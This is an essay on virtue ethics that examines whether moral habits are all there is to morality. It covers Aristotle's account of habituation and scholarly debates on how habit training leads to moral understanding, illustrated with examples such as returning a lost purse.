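# Virtue ethics and moral habit: whether good habits are all there is to morality

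## What could it mean to say that moral habits are all there is?

Virtue ethics is one of the three main approaches in normative ethics, the part of moral philosophy concerned with how people should live and act. It centres on the virtues, the traits that make someone a good person, such as honesty, courage and generosity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) traces the approach to Plato and Aristotle in the West and to Mencius and Confucius in the East. It dominated Western moral philosophy at least until the Enlightenment, faded in the nineteenth century and returned in the late 1950s, after the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe attacked the theories then in fashion. Habit has always been important in the tradition because Aristotle thought that people acquire good character by practice. Some writers go further and claim that morality consists only of good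 habits. That claim can mean at least five things, some of which are much easier to believe than others.

A habit is a tendency, acquired by repetition, to act in a certain way in familiar circumstances without deliberating. The American psychologist and philosopher William James described how habits form in *Talks to Teachers on Psychology* (1899). People do a thing with difficulty at first, then more easily, and finally "with hardly any consciousness at all", much as a creased sheet of paper falls back into the same fold. His examples included dressing, greeting people and raising one's hat.

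A disposition is broader than a habit. It is any standing tendency to act, feel or notice in certain ways. A quick temper and a fear of heights are both dispositions, and a person can have either without having practised it. Habits and virtues are dispositions too, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a virtue as one that "goes all the way down, unlike a habit such as being a tea-drinker". On this account, an honest person has characteristic ways of noticing, valuing, feeling and choosing, as well as of acting. Whether the contrast is fair to habits is part of the dispute.

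The two rivals of virtue ethics are consequentialism and deontology. Consequentialists judge by results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* sets out the classic version, on which an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of good over bad than anything else the agent could have done on that occasion. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, the best-known utilitarians, took the good to be pleasure and the bad to be pain.

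Deontologists judge an act by whether it conforms to a moral norm. Most of them hold that morality forbids some acts however much good those acts would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives the example of a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for the organs. If nothing else of importance follows from the killing, consequentialists would favour it. A deontologist would reply that the surgeon still may not kill the patient.

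Deontologists and consequentialists also have accounts of character. A theory is act-based if its defenders first settle which acts are right and then define good character by reference to those acts. Deontology usually takes this form, with the good person being the one who reliably does what duty requires. Consequentialism often does too, though a consequentialist can also judge a trait directly by its consequences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* lists character traits with actions, laws and policies among the things that utilitarians assess by their results. Virtue ethicists also take consequences and rules into account. For example, a person who gave money away without caring whether it helped anyone would be a poor model of generosity. The three camps disagree about what is basic. Virtue ethicists do not define the virtues in terms of anything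 more fundamental, such as right acts or good results, and they explain at least some other moral notions through the virtues.

### Four people and a purse

Suppose that on four different days a woman drops a full purse on a crowded street and walks on without noticing. Each time, a different person picks it up and gives it back.

Rosa returns the purse by routine. She has handed back dropped gloves and forgotten umbrellas since she was small, and she holds out the purse before she has thought about it. Colin stops to consider what the money is worth to the owner, what it would be worth to him, and what would happen to trust between strangers if people kept what they found. He concludes that returning it has the best consequences. Dora returns it without weighing the consequences, because it belongs to someone else and she thinks one has a duty to return what belongs to others. Leah sees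 a woman who is about to discover that her money is gone, and finds that reason enough to run after her.

An act consequentialist judges all four acts equally right, assuming that none of the finders could have done more good with the purse. The differences between the finders matter only for their consequences. Rosa's routine does well by that standard, since it is quick and still works when she is tired. Colin thinks about the very things that make the act right, according to consequentialists, and that is to his credit. But his method is slow, and he may miscalculate in his own favour while he is holding someone else's money. Dora's firmness is valuable because owners can count on it. The consequentialist praises Leah's concern for other people because it will probably do good in many other places too.

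A deontologist also judges all four acts right, since each conforms to the duty to return other people's property. She would praise Dora most, for returning the purse because it was her duty. Immanuel Kant, the most influential deontologist, gave special credit to this motive. Colin acted rightly, but his reasoning would have let him keep the purse if his calculation had come out differently. Rosa's routine and Leah's sympathy help them act in line with duty, and a deontologist can value both for that. But neither woman considered the owner's claim to the purse, which will bother a deontologist more than it would a consequentialist.

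Virtue ethicists look at what each finder took as a reason. Leah responded wholeheartedly to something that matters, which is most of what virtue ethicists want from a kind person. Dora may do equally well by their standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes honest people as those who recognise "To do otherwise would be dishonest" as the relevant reason, and Dora's thought is close to that.

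If she had to fight down a wish to keep the cash, she showed continence, which means doing the right thing by overcoming a desire to do otherwise. A fully virtuous person has no such struggle. The encyclopedia gives its own purse example, in a discussion drawing on the British philosopher Philippa Foot. A very poor woman who returns a full purse deserves extra admiration because her circumstances make it hard, but a woman who finds it hard only because she wants what isn't hers does not.

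Colin may have shown benevolence, but he did not act from honesty. A virtue ethicist would want to know more about Rosa before judging her character. Someone who has only seen her return a hundred purses cannot tell why she does it, or whether she would be dismayed to hear that her brother had kept one.

### A sentence that Aristotle did not write

If habits were all there is to morality, Rosa would lack nothing. Many people have met a version of this idea in a sentence usually attributed to Aristotle: "Excellence, then, is not an act but a habit."

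The attribution to Aristotle is wrong. In *getting it right*, a post to a scholarly mailing list, Willard McCarty (2006) of King's College London described his search for the source. He found a reference to Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, and Wikiquote listed the quotation as confirmed, but he could not match it to Aristotle's text. He eventually found the exact words in a popular history of philosophy by the American writer Will Durant. In Check Your Fact's *FACT CHECK* (2019), the philosopher Jonathan Buttaci called the line a well-known misattribution, "Aristotelian in spirit but not in the letter".

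It is doubtful that the sentence captures even the spirit of Aristotle's view, if "habit" has its everyday meaning. Durant, in *The Story of Philosophy* (1926), placed it between two quotations from the *Ethics*. The first, that the virtues "are formed in man by his doing the actions", is about how people acquire them. The second, that one swallow does not make a spring, nor one day a happy life, is about how long a life has to go well. Neither amounts to the claim that a virtue is a habit. Durant inferred what a virtue is from how people acquire it, which is unreliable because a thing can differ from what produces it, as a scar differs from a cut.

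Aristotle wrote in Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that moral virtue "comes about as a result of habit", and that people become just by doing just actions, as they become builders by building. It is easy to confuse a result of habit with a habit, and one online edition prints the heading "Moral virtue is a kind of habit" over this passage. Durant's fuller summary, one page before his famous line, is also better than that line. He wrote there that excellence depends on "clear judgment, self-control, symmetry of desire, artistry of means", little of which sounds like Rosa's arm.

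### Five claims

The *acquisition claim*, whose best-known proponent is Aristotle, is that people become good only through repeated practice. In the purse example, it implies that Leah could not have become someone who responds as she does without years of acting well in smaller matters. It leaves open what she now has as a result of that practice.

The *identity claim* is that a virtue is nothing more than a habit. If so, Leah's eye for other people's losses is a habit of the same kind as Rosa's, and the two women differ only in which habits they have. James came close to this view, telling an audience of teachers that "our virtues are habits as much as our vices" and that life, so far as it has definite form, is "but a mass of habits". But he included emotional and intellectual habits, so the word covers much of what other people call character. In *Are you a virtue ethicist at heart?*,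 a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter put the claim more bluntly, writing that bravery is "nothing but a disposition to actions". Another suggested renaming virtue ethics "habit ethics", and someone replied that philosophers mean something very different by it.

The *sufficiency claim* is that good habits are enough for living morally, and that reflection adds nothing people need. If this is right, Rosa has everything that matters, and Colin and Dora are doing unnecessary work. It is hard to find anyone who holds the claim outright. The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott came close in *The Tower of Babel* (1948), where he complained that the self-conscious pursuit of ideals had come to dominate habit, though he still gave that pursuit a subordinate role.

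The *priority claim* is that acts are right because of their relation to good character, not the other way round. Giving back the purse would ultimately be right because of the motives behind it, or because a good person would do it. The owner's property right and her need for the money would matter only because a good person cares about them. The American philosopher Michael Slote, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds a version of this claim, since he understands rightness "in terms of good motivations".

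The *convention claim* is that calling something morally good only means that it is a habit the society approves of. The American anthropologist Ruth Benedict, in *Anthropology and the Abnormal* (1934), called morality "a convenient term for socially approved habits". On this view, pocketing the purse would be morally good in a town where people habitually kept what they found and everyone approved.

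Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another, as Aristotle and James did. Aristotle accepted the acquisition claim but rejected the sufficiency claim, because he thought that full virtue also takes practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and judge well what to do. James leaned towards the identity claim but also rejected the sufficiency claim. He wanted to hand the details of daily life to "the effortless custody of automatism" so that people's higher powers of mind would be free for their proper work. On that view, Rosa's routine is good partly because it frees her attention for cases that routine cannot settle.

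The priority claim does not depend on the acquisition claim. Suppose that Leah was a thief until last week, when some shock changed her overnight. James, although he had great faith in habit, granted that sudden conversions happen. If good motives make an act right, she acted rightly in running after the owner, even without any practice. Someone who holds the acquisition claim would say that she is not yet a good person, whatever she did today. A consequentialist can accept the acquisition and identity claims but reject the priority claim. On this view, Rosa became honest by practice, her honesty is only a habit, and the habit is good because owners get their purses back.

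The identity claim and the priority claim are harder to hold together. The LessWrong commenter who reduced bravery to a disposition to act also argued that character cannot come before action, because we can't specify a disposition without saying which actions it leads to. The argument has some force against anyone who thinks that virtues are only habits of acting. After years of practice, a pickpocket also acts without deliberation. The obvious way to distinguish Rosa's virtue from the pickpocket's habit is by what each of them does with purses, but that explains the virtue in terms of the acts. Defenders of the priority claim can avoid this problem by giving up the identity claim. If Leah's virtue includes what she notices and cares about, they can admire that without first deciding which acts are right.

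Someone who wants to keep the identity claim could turn instead to the convention claim and say that Rosa's habit is better than the pickpocket's because the people around her approve of it. But in the town where finders keep, children learn to pocket purses as smoothly as Rosa returns them, and their elders approve. Someone who holds only the acquisition and identity claims can still object that the town is training its children badly, while someone who holds the convention claim can say only that people elsewhere approve of different habits.

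## How does repeated action form character, according to Aristotle?

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle wrote that lawgivers make citizens good by forming habits in them, and that good constitutions differ from bad ones in how well they do this. He would therefore have blamed the laws and customs of the town where children learn to pocket purses. He begins his account of habit by asking which part of a person training can change.

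### Two kinds of virtue

In Book 1 of the *Ethics*, Aristotle divided the human soul into a part that reasons and a part that does not. Some of the non-reasoning part keeps the body fed and growing, and has nothing to do with virtue. The rest is desire, which cannot reason but can listen to reason, as a child listens to a father. Aristotle thought desire was distinct from reason because when people struggle with temptation, something in them pulls against their judgement, like a paralysed limb that swings left when its owner means to move it right. He thought it could respond to reason because people warn and encourage one another, which would otherwise be pointless.

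Aristotle distinguished virtues of thought, such as practical wisdom, which are good conditions of the reasoning part of the soul, from virtues of character, such as temperance and generosity, which are good conditions of desire and feeling. In Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he wrote that people acquire virtues of thought mainly through teaching, which takes experience and time, and virtues of character through habit. He noted that *ēthikē*, the Greek word behind the English "ethical", is a slight variation on *ethos*, meaning habit or custom. The etymology proves little by itself, but he had two better arguments that virtues of character come from habit.

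Aristotle's first argument compares people's character traits with a stone's tendency to fall. A stone falls by nature, and nobody could train it to rise by throwing it into the air ten thousand times. People can become brave or cowardly depending on how they practise, so neither trait is natural to them in the way that falling is natural to a stone. His second argument compares virtues with the senses. People have the power of sight before they use it, and did not get it by looking at things. They acquire virtues through practice, however, and have to do brave things before they have courage.

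Neither argument shows that all children start out equal. Aristotle also held that virtue is not contrary to nature, since nature makes people able to acquire it. Masi (2025), in *Habit, Choice, and Action*, reads him as saying that natural endowment is neither enough for virtue nor its most important condition.

### What practice does

Aristotle compares becoming virtuous to learning a craft. People become builders by building and lyre-players by playing the lyre, and in the same way he thought they become just by doing just acts. But practice can also make people bad lyre-players, which is why they need teachers. Someone who plays with poor technique for ten years will find it very hard to correct. This is why Aristotle said that the habits people form in youth make "all the difference".

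Aristotle also compared virtue with physical strength. Too much or too little exercise ruins strength, while the right amount builds it. Strong people are then best able to do the exercise that made them strong. Similarly, people who run from everything become cowards, and people who rush at every danger become rash. Those who learn to stand their ground become brave, which makes it easier to stand their ground next time.

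The comparison with crafts has limits. In Book 6, Aristotle observed that someone who makes a mistake on purpose is a better craftsman than someone who makes it unintentionally, but that the reverse is true of virtue. A pianist who hits a wrong note as a joke may still be excellent, but a shopkeeper who short-changes a customer on purpose is less honest than one who miscounts.

### Learning temperance

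Temperance is the virtue concerned with bodily pleasures, chiefly those of food, drink and sex. In Book 3 Aristotle called it easier to practise than courage, because chances to practise with pleasures come up all the time and are safe. His remarks in several books fit together into a sequence showing how someone learns temperance, though he never followed a single learner from start to finish. Suppose a small boy called Tom eats sweets until he feels sick.

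Tom is unlikely to grow out of this by himself. Aristotle thought that children are ruled by their appetites, and that indulging an appetite strengthens it until it may drive out the power to reason. So Tom's father stops him after two sweets, day after day. Tom now acts as a temperate boy would, but because he has to. His father may punish him if he takes more. Aristotle called punishment a kind of cure that works by opposites, since it attaches pain to something the child enjoys too much.

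At first Tom hates stopping. After some months he minds less, since, as Aristotle says in Book 10, a way of living is no longer painful once it has become customary. Eventually he may be pleased to have stopped. This change in feeling is essential to Aristotle's account. In Book 2, he treats the pleasure or pain that people take in their acts as the sign of their character. People who abstain are temperate if they are glad to do so, but not if they resent it. Tom's father therefore could not tell whether his son was temperate from the number of sweets he ate. Scholars disagree about how enforced practice produces the new pleasure, and about how much Tom comes to understand along the way.

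Over the years Tom's new likes and dislikes settle into a state of character. Aristotle said that people control the beginning of such a state but do not notice its gradual progress, any more than they notice an illness coming on. As an adult Tom wants pleasant things in moderation, when they are good for him or at least harmless, and he does not long for the rest, so he no longer needs anyone to stop him.

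Courage also develops through practice, in this case at facing frightening things, but taking pleasure in brave acts is a less reliable sign of it. Aristotle acknowledged in Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that brave people find wounds and death painful, and that the better their lives are, the more it pains them to risk death. He compared them to boxers, who want the crown but do not enjoy the blows. He proposed judging courage instead by how people react to sudden alarms. People can prepare for a danger they see coming, but when it takes them by surprise they have to act from the character they already have.

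### Why argument is not enough

Aristotle said in Book 10 that arguments are not enough to make people good. He thought they encourage young people who already love what is fine, but have little effect on most people, who are moved more by fear of punishment than by shame. Someone who lives by feeling will not listen to an argument against living that way, or understand it if he does. Habit must therefore prepare pupils to like and dislike the right things before a teacher's arguments can help them, as a farmer prepares the soil before sowing.

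Aristotle therefore thought the law should regulate how children grow up, since few people enjoy a disciplined life when they are young. It should cover adults too, because they have to keep practising. He complained that Sparta was almost the only city whose lawgiver had attended to upbringing and habits. Where the city neglects them, parents should do what they can. They have some advantages, because their children are fond of them and they can suit the training to each child, just as a boxing coach teaches different pupils different styles.

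This makes it harder to hold adults responsible for their characters, since the children in the purse-pocketing town did not choose their upbringing. Aristotle answered in Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people become unjust by cheating and self-indulgent by drinking, and that at the start they could have acted otherwise. They may be unable to change now, but someone who has thrown a stone cannot call it back either, and is still responsible for throwing it. This answer fits an adult who drifts into drinking better than it fits a child whose parents taught him to steal. Aristotle concluded only that people are "somehow partly responsible" for their states of character.

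### The definition of virtue

Before defining virtue of character, Aristotle asked whether it is a feeling, a capacity for feeling, or a state of character. Virtue cannot be a feeling, because we don't praise or blame people simply for being angry or afraid, and because these feelings come without choice. It cannot be a capacity for feeling either, because people have such capacities by nature and are not good or bad for having them. That leaves a state of character, which is how well or badly a person is disposed towards feelings. Someone whose anger is always too violent or too weak, for example, is in a bad state with regard to anger.

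Aristotle defined virtue as "a state of character concerned with choice, lying in a mean". This mean is relative to us, and reason determines it as a person of practical wisdom would.

Aristotle's word for a state of character is *hexis*. Philosophers dispute whether a *hexis* is a kind of habit, but on Aristotle's account it clearly governs feelings as well as acts.

Aristotle described virtue as "concerned with choice," and he defined choice as a deliberate desire for something in our power. A person who wants some end works out how to reach it, and then wants to take the step they have settled on. A doctor, for instance, deliberates about how to heal a patient, not whether to. In *Aristotle on Virtue of Character and the Authority of Reason*, Müller lists six possible meanings of "concerned with choice," including that virtue results from choices and that choices result from virtue. He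 argues that a virtue makes people prone to making decisions, and that their desires follow those decisions.

Aristotle says that virtue lies in a mean relative to us, between too much and too little. If ten pounds of food are too much for someone and two are too little, a trainer should not automatically prescribe six, which might be too little for Milo, a famous wrestler, and too much for a beginner. The mean for feelings and acts also varies with the circumstances. Courage lies between cowardice and rashness, and generosity between meanness and wastefulness. People should have feelings "at the right times, with reference to the right objects, towards the right people", and with the right motive. The mean is therefore not always a moderate feeling, and great anger at a great wrong could lie in it. Some acts have no mean. Aristotle said that adultery, theft and murder are always wrong, so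 choosing the right time or partner cannot make adultery right.

Aristotle defines virtue partly by what reason and the practically wise person would determine. As he admitted at the start of Book 6, this does not tell anyone what to do in a particular case. It is like telling a sick person to take whatever medicines a doctor would prescribe. He thought that ethics could offer only an outline, and that people have to judge what suits the occasion, as doctors and navigators do. But the definition does rule out the idea that a virtue is simply a tendency to repeat the same behaviour, because the right response changes with the situation.

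### The circle

In Book 2, Aristotle raised an objection to his own account. It can be set out in three steps:

1. People become just by doing just acts.
2. Anyone who does just acts is already just, as anyone who writes grammatically already knows grammar.
3. So people would have to be just before they could become just.

If this argument were sound, nobody could acquire a virtue by practice. Aristotle rejected the second step, that anyone who acts virtuously must already be virtuous. Similar reasoning fails even for grammar, because a child can write a correct sentence by luck or by taking dictation. She knows grammar only if she writes correctly from her own knowledge.

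It is even less true of the virtues. If a table is well made, it is a good table, whatever the carpenter was thinking. But a just act may have been done by someone who did not act justly. To act as a just person does, someone has to meet three conditions:

- She knows what she is doing.
- She chooses the act, and chooses it for its own sake.
- She acts from a firm and unchangeable character.

A girl who returns a dropped purse because her mother tells her to does a just act. She probably knows what she is doing but does not yet choose the act for its own sake or do it from a firm character. If she keeps doing such things, she may in time meet all three of these conditions. Aristotle could therefore say that just acts make people just without assuming that the learner is already just.

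Aristotle's reply removes the contradiction, but it does not explain how a girl who returns purses out of obedience to her mother comes to return them for their owners' sake. He said only that the second and third conditions "result from often doing just and temperate acts".

He also wrote that knowledge counts for little in having a virtue, while the other two conditions count for everything. This is surprising, given how much he says elsewhere about practical wisdom. He may have had in mind knowledge that people get from lectures, since he went on to criticise those who discuss virtue instead of practising it.

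### Practical wisdom and full virtue

Practical wisdom is a virtue of thought, which Aristotle defined in Book 6 as a true and reasoned state of capacity to act with regard to human goods. It is not a science, because sciences deal with what cannot be otherwise, and nobody deliberates about that. It is not a craft either, because a craft aims at a product, while good action is its own aim. His example was the Athenian statesman Pericles, who could see what was good for himself and for other people.

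A practically wise person has to know particular facts as well as general truths. Someone who knows that light meat is healthy, but not which meats are light, is less likely to improve anyone's health than someone who just knows that chicken is good for you. Learning particular facts takes experience. Aristotle thought this was why young people can be excellent mathematicians but are not practically wise.

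According to Aristotle, virtue of character makes people aim at the right goal, and practical wisdom makes them take the right means to it. He distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, which is the ability to achieve any goal, good or bad. A swindler can be clever, but his vice gives him a false view of what is worth pursuing, so he cannot be practically wise.

Full virtue also requires practical wisdom. Aristotle accepted that some people seem to be brave or just from birth, and he called such traits natural virtue. Children and animals can have it. But without reason it can do harm, just as a strong body moving without sight can fall heavily. For example, a naturally generous boy might give his lunch to a friend who is allergic to it. He means well, but he needs to learn what will help. Natural virtue becomes virtue in the strict sense when a person acquires practical wisdom.

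According to Aristotle, nobody can be fully good without practical wisdom, or practically wise without being good. He also inferred that anyone with practical wisdom has all the virtues, though natural virtues can occur separately. This is a very high standard, since a person who is brave but mean would not have full courage. The mutual dependence of goodness and practical wisdom need not create another circle like the one in Book 2, as long as character and judgement can improve together. The years of practice that shape a learner's desires also give her experience of particular cases.

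### Continence

If Tom had learned always to stop eating at the right point but still wanted more, he would be continent rather than temperate. Dora would be continent too if she had to resist a wish to keep the cash. In Book 7 of *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle contrasted continent and temperate people with two kinds of people who give in. The differences are easiest to see if four diners who have each had enough are offered another slice of cake.

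| Diner | Judgement | Desire | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperate | I should refuse | Does not want it | Refuses |
| Continent | I should refuse | Wants it | Refuses |
| Incontinent | I should refuse | Wants it | Eats it |
| Self-indulgent | I should enjoy it | Wants it | Eats it |

Someone who saw only what the diners ate could not tell the first from the second, or the third from the fourth. Continence is a good condition, but according to Book 1, the temperate person's desires agree with reason on everything.

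Scholars disagree about how a virtuous person's desires come to match their reason. Müller reports that most think reason can influence desires only by drawing attention to things a person already finds pleasant or painful. He argues instead that virtuous people's desires follow reason's decisions directly, because these people have become attached to deliberating and deciding well. On the majority view, habituation gives people good tastes, and reason can only appeal to those, whereas on Müller's view it also makes people ready to want something new when they see that they should.

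### How far the acquisition claim reaches

Aristotle applied the acquisition claim to virtues of character. He wrote that without doing just and temperate acts, no one "would have even a prospect of becoming good". He compared people who only theorise about virtue to patients who listen carefully to their doctors but do nothing they are told. He supported the claim with analogies to crafts and health, and with common observations about upbringing and law. These make it plausible that desires usually need training, but they do not rule out the sudden conversions that James allowed.

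Practical wisdom depends on good character, and so indirectly on habituation, but it also takes teaching and long experience. A well-brought-up twenty-year-old might have the right desires and still give her savings to the wrong charity because she lacks experience.

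## How can training in habits lead to moral understanding?

Suppose a six-year-old, Nina, returns lost purses out of obedience to her mother. By the age of twenty, she may understand why a purse should go back and have a motive of her own for returning it. Obedience does not obviously supply either, and Aristotle did not explain how a child like her comes to return purses for their owners' sake.

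### Peters's paradox

The British philosopher of education R. S. Peters called this problem the paradox of moral education in *Reason and Habit* (1974). He wrote that children must "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". The paradox can be set out in five steps:

1. Training in habits is unreflective. Children repeat what adults require until they do it without thinking.
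2. Adults impose the training, and they supply the motives for it, such as praise and punishment.
3. A virtuous person reflects, and acts from motives of her own.
4. Habits that children form in this way persist, and they resist later reflection.
5. So training in habits should prevent people from becoming virtuous.

The conclusion is awkward because there seems to be no other way to begin. Small children cannot follow an argument about justice.

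Atli Harðarson's *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke's Second Perfection* (2021) treats the problem as a puzzle rather than a logical contradiction. That seems right, because unreflective training could still produce a reflective person, just as babbling comes before speech. Assuming otherwise repeats Durant's mistake of inferring what a virtue is from how people acquire it. For there to be a contradiction, early habits would also have to persist and resist reflection, and whether they do is partly a question for psychologists. According to Randall Curren's *Motivational Dimensions of Moral Learning* (2013), Peters himself thought so.

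Still, anyone who rejects the conclusion should be able to explain how Nina gets from obedience to understanding. Aristotle's interpreters disagree about what she learns by practising and whether she learns it through pleasure or pain.

### Learning through pleasure

The British classicist Myles Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on learning to be good*, bases his account on a distinction in Book 1 of the *Ethics* between "the that" and "the because". People who have "the that" know that certain acts are just or noble (also translated as "fine"). People who also have "the because" understand why. Aristotle quotes the poet Hesiod, who calls the person who knows everything for himself best, the person who takes sound advice good, and the person who does neither useless. Burnyeat takes the first to be the practically wise person and the second to be a well-brought-up student who is ready for lectures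 on ethics.

Nina's mother can tell her that returning purses is just, and Nina may believe it. On Burnyeat's account, she has not learned it for herself until she has done such things under guidance and come to enjoy them because they are just, rather than for a biscuit afterwards. If she enjoys returning a purse for that reason, she already sees something good in the act. Burnyeat therefore thinks that learning to enjoy just acts is the same process as learning that they are worth doing. Nina's motive is now her own, although she cannot yet explain why the act is just. When she can, she may correct some of her earlier judgements.

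Burnyeat's evidence comes from several parts of the *Ethics*. In Book 1, Aristotle listed habituation, along with induction and perception, as a way people grasp starting points. He also wrote there that people who love what is noble take pleasure in virtuous acts. In Book 10, he wrote that the capacity for noble joy and noble hatred grows from habit. These passages are good evidence that Aristotle thought people gain knowledge through practice, but weaker evidence that he thought learners gain it through pleasure, since the people who enjoy virtuous acts in Book 1 already love what is noble.

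Burnyeat's main critic is Howard Curzer, who argues in *Aristotle's Painful Path to Virtue* (2002) that virtuous acts are often unpleasant even for virtuous people, as Aristotle admitted in the case of courage, and that learners will enjoy them even less. A child who badly wants the money in a purse does not enjoy giving it back. Aristotle did say that things stop being painful once they are customary, but that doesn't make them pleasant.

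Curzer also objects that if Nina can enjoy returning the purse as a just act only once she values justice, the enjoyment cannot have taught her to value it. Burnyeat's defenders could answer that valuing and enjoyment grow together. A child who cares a little about her friend enjoys sharing with him a little, and next time she cares more. This is plausible, but it assumes that she already cared a little, which practice does not explain.

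### Learning through shame

Curzer finds five components in Aristotle's description of the virtuous person: she can tell which acts are virtuous, understands why they are, wants to do them for their own sake, reliably acts well, and reliably has the right feelings. Curzer thinks it is easy to see how practice makes people act reliably. He notes that Aristotle thought people learn why acts are virtuous through teaching, and that he suggested music to train the feelings. The ability to identify virtuous acts and the desire to do them for their own sake still need to be explained.

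According to Curzer, people learn to be moral through pain. At first they avoid wrongdoing because they fear punishment. Gradually they internalise the punishment, until they feel ashamed of a wrong act even when nobody will punish them. If Nina once kept a purse she had found and her mother made her face the owner, she might remember how that felt the next time she found one.

Much in the *Ethics* supports Curzer. Aristotle called punishment a cure. In Book 4 he wrote that young people should be prone to shame, because they live by their feelings and make many mistakes. In Book 10 he contrasted people who respond to shame with the many, who respond only to fear. He also compared habituation to preparing soil, and Curzer concludes from this that habituation must come before teaching and does not include it. On his view, adults may stop a child from acting wrongly and let her discover the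 right act for herself, but telling her which act is right counts as teaching.

Denise Vigani (2024), in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, objects that Aristotle expected habituation to continue in adult life, so at least some teaching must accompany it. She adds that if learners only needed someone to stop them, enforcers would be enough, but Aristotle said they need teachers.

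Her other, more damaging objection is that Curzer conflates punishment and shame, although Aristotle treated them as different motives in the passage about the many. It is hard to see how fear of a penalty could turn into shame by repetition alone. A child who fears punishment may learn to steal more carefully. To feel ashamed, she has to care what someone thinks of her, and that usually starts with affection or admiration.

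What people feel ashamed of also depends on whose opinion they care about. In the town where finders keep what they find, a boy might feel ashamed of having returned a purse. Harðarson, who values shame highly, concedes that some people who want honour merely conform to norms they have never thought about.

Marta Jimenez (2019) argues in *Empeiria and Good Habits in Aristotle's Ethics* that learners need experience (*empeiria*) as well as good habits. Good habits give learners the right aims, and experience enables them to recognise when those aims are at stake and find a way to achieve them. Jimenez points out that Aristotle sets these as separate requirements for students of ethics in Book 1, with experience of life in one chapter and good habits in the next.

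Jimenez also uses Aristotle's comparison of two kinds of soldier in Book 3. Professional soldiers have experience but lack good habits, so they can tell a false alarm from a real one but run when the odds turn against them. Citizen soldiers, who have good habits but lack experience, stay and die because they would be ashamed to run. Neither group has true courage, and Jimenez takes their different failings as evidence that people get different things from habit and from experience.

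The soldiers illustrate the difference between experience and habituation well, but Jimenez grants that the two are hard to separate in most lives. Nina, for example, forms the habit of returning purses by returning them, and she learns from the same acts what losing a purse means to people. Other scholars, including John McDowell, therefore think that habituation by itself produces a primitive form of practical wisdom. Experience and good habits together still do not amount to "the because". Jimenez thinks that they prepare people to understand and judge arguments about what is noble, but people still have to learn the arguments.

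### Learning to see

Burnyeat and Curzer both place explanation late in moral education. The American philosopher Nancy Sherman, in a 1989 book on Aristotle that Curren discusses at length, thought that delaying explanation made the paradox insoluble. If practice were mechanical repetition, she argued, the transition from childhood to moral maturity would be "mysterious". She concluded that practice must involve judgement from the start, and that adults must coach children rather than drill them.

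Sherman's argument depends on the view that being angry is partly believing that someone has wronged you. On this view, a child cannot learn to be angry at the right times without learning to tell an insult from an accident. Sherman held that this takes "some dialogue and verbal exchange about what one sees (and feels)". When Nina's mother says, "Look, she's turning out her pockets," she is teaching Nina to notice the owner's distress as well as telling her what to do. Curren compares this to the way a young string player learns through coaching to hear qualities in her playing that she could not have imagined before.

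Sherman drew on Aristotle's views that desire can respond to reason and that nobody is fully good without practical wisdom. She also cited his remarks in the *Metaphysics* that people naturally desire to know and enjoy using their senses. But none of these passages is about how to train children. When Aristotle did discuss training children, he contrasted habit with teaching, and he wrote in the *Politics* that education must use habit before reason. Sherman's account is therefore more convincing as a description of how children learn than as a report of what Aristotle thought. As a description, it still casts doubt on the claim that training in habits has to be unreflective.

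Margaret Hampson makes a more cautious case in *Aristotle on the nature of ethos and ethismos*. Aristotle said that virtue of character arises from habit, and Hampson argues that it is misleading to call habituation "non-rational". Aristotle described habituation as a process of action and activity, which leaves open that learners develop many different capacities along the way. In *The learner's motivation and the structure of habituation in Aristotle*, Hampson also rejects the view that learners must already act from virtuous motives to become virtuous. If she is right, Nina can begin by simply obeying and still become virtuous.

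Hampson needs to explain why some activities develop a child's judgement and others don't. After ten years of obedience, one child becomes just and another servile, though both have been active throughout. Dioné Harley's *The Goal of Habituation in Aristotle* takes the opposite approach. She calls her account "neo-mechanical" and rejects the widespread view that learners come to recognise acts as noble, and enjoy their nobility, during habituation. If habituation achieves less than Burnyeat and Sherman believed, learners have more to gain from whatever follows it.

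### Saying "please" and "thank you"

Vigani tests the paradox on a habit that looks as mindless as any. She describes how parents typically teach a child to say "please" and "thank you", without claiming that most of them do it consistently:

- They say the words themselves, often before the child can talk.
- When she begins to ask for things, they repeat her request with "please" added, and she copies them.
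- Later they only prompt her, with "What do you say?"
- The prompts become subtler, until a raised eyebrow or an expectant pause is enough.
- Eventually she says the words before anyone prompts her.

None of this requires explaining why manners matter, which would not interest an eighteen-month-old. Vigani therefore agrees with Curzer that habituation can take place without explicit teaching. But she points out that a child who sees a raised eyebrow still has to work out what she has left out and correct herself, so she is reflecting while she forms the habit.

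Vigani also denies that the child's motives have to remain external. Parents often use sticker charts for potty training but not to teach a child to say "thank you". She cites an experiment by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello in which rewards made twenty-month-olds less inclined to help, while praise did not. On Vigani's account, the child copies people she loves and trusts, and comes to think of herself as someone who does what they do. She may then be ashamed when she needs a reminder and proud when she doesn't. This account includes both the shame that Curzer emphasised and a pleasure of the kind that Burnyeat was looking for.

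She then turns to research on athletes to explain how practice could change what people notice. Expert cricket batters can use the bowler's stride and release to tell roughly where a ball will bounce, even before it leaves the bowler's hand. Novices can see the same movements but do not know which ones matter. Baseball players at Duke University practise this in virtual reality. They watch a pitch and call it a ball or a strike, and after each correct call the simulation stops earlier, so they have to rely on earlier cues.

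Vigani suggests that parents train attention too. When a father waits for his child to say "thank you", he turns her attention back to the person who helped her. Afterwards, he might ask whether she saw how pleased her grandmother was. Parents can also use a method from ski instructors, who may ask a class to cross an icy slope with their weight on both feet, then on the downhill foot, and say which works better. Because the learners find the answer themselves, they have their own reason to accept it.

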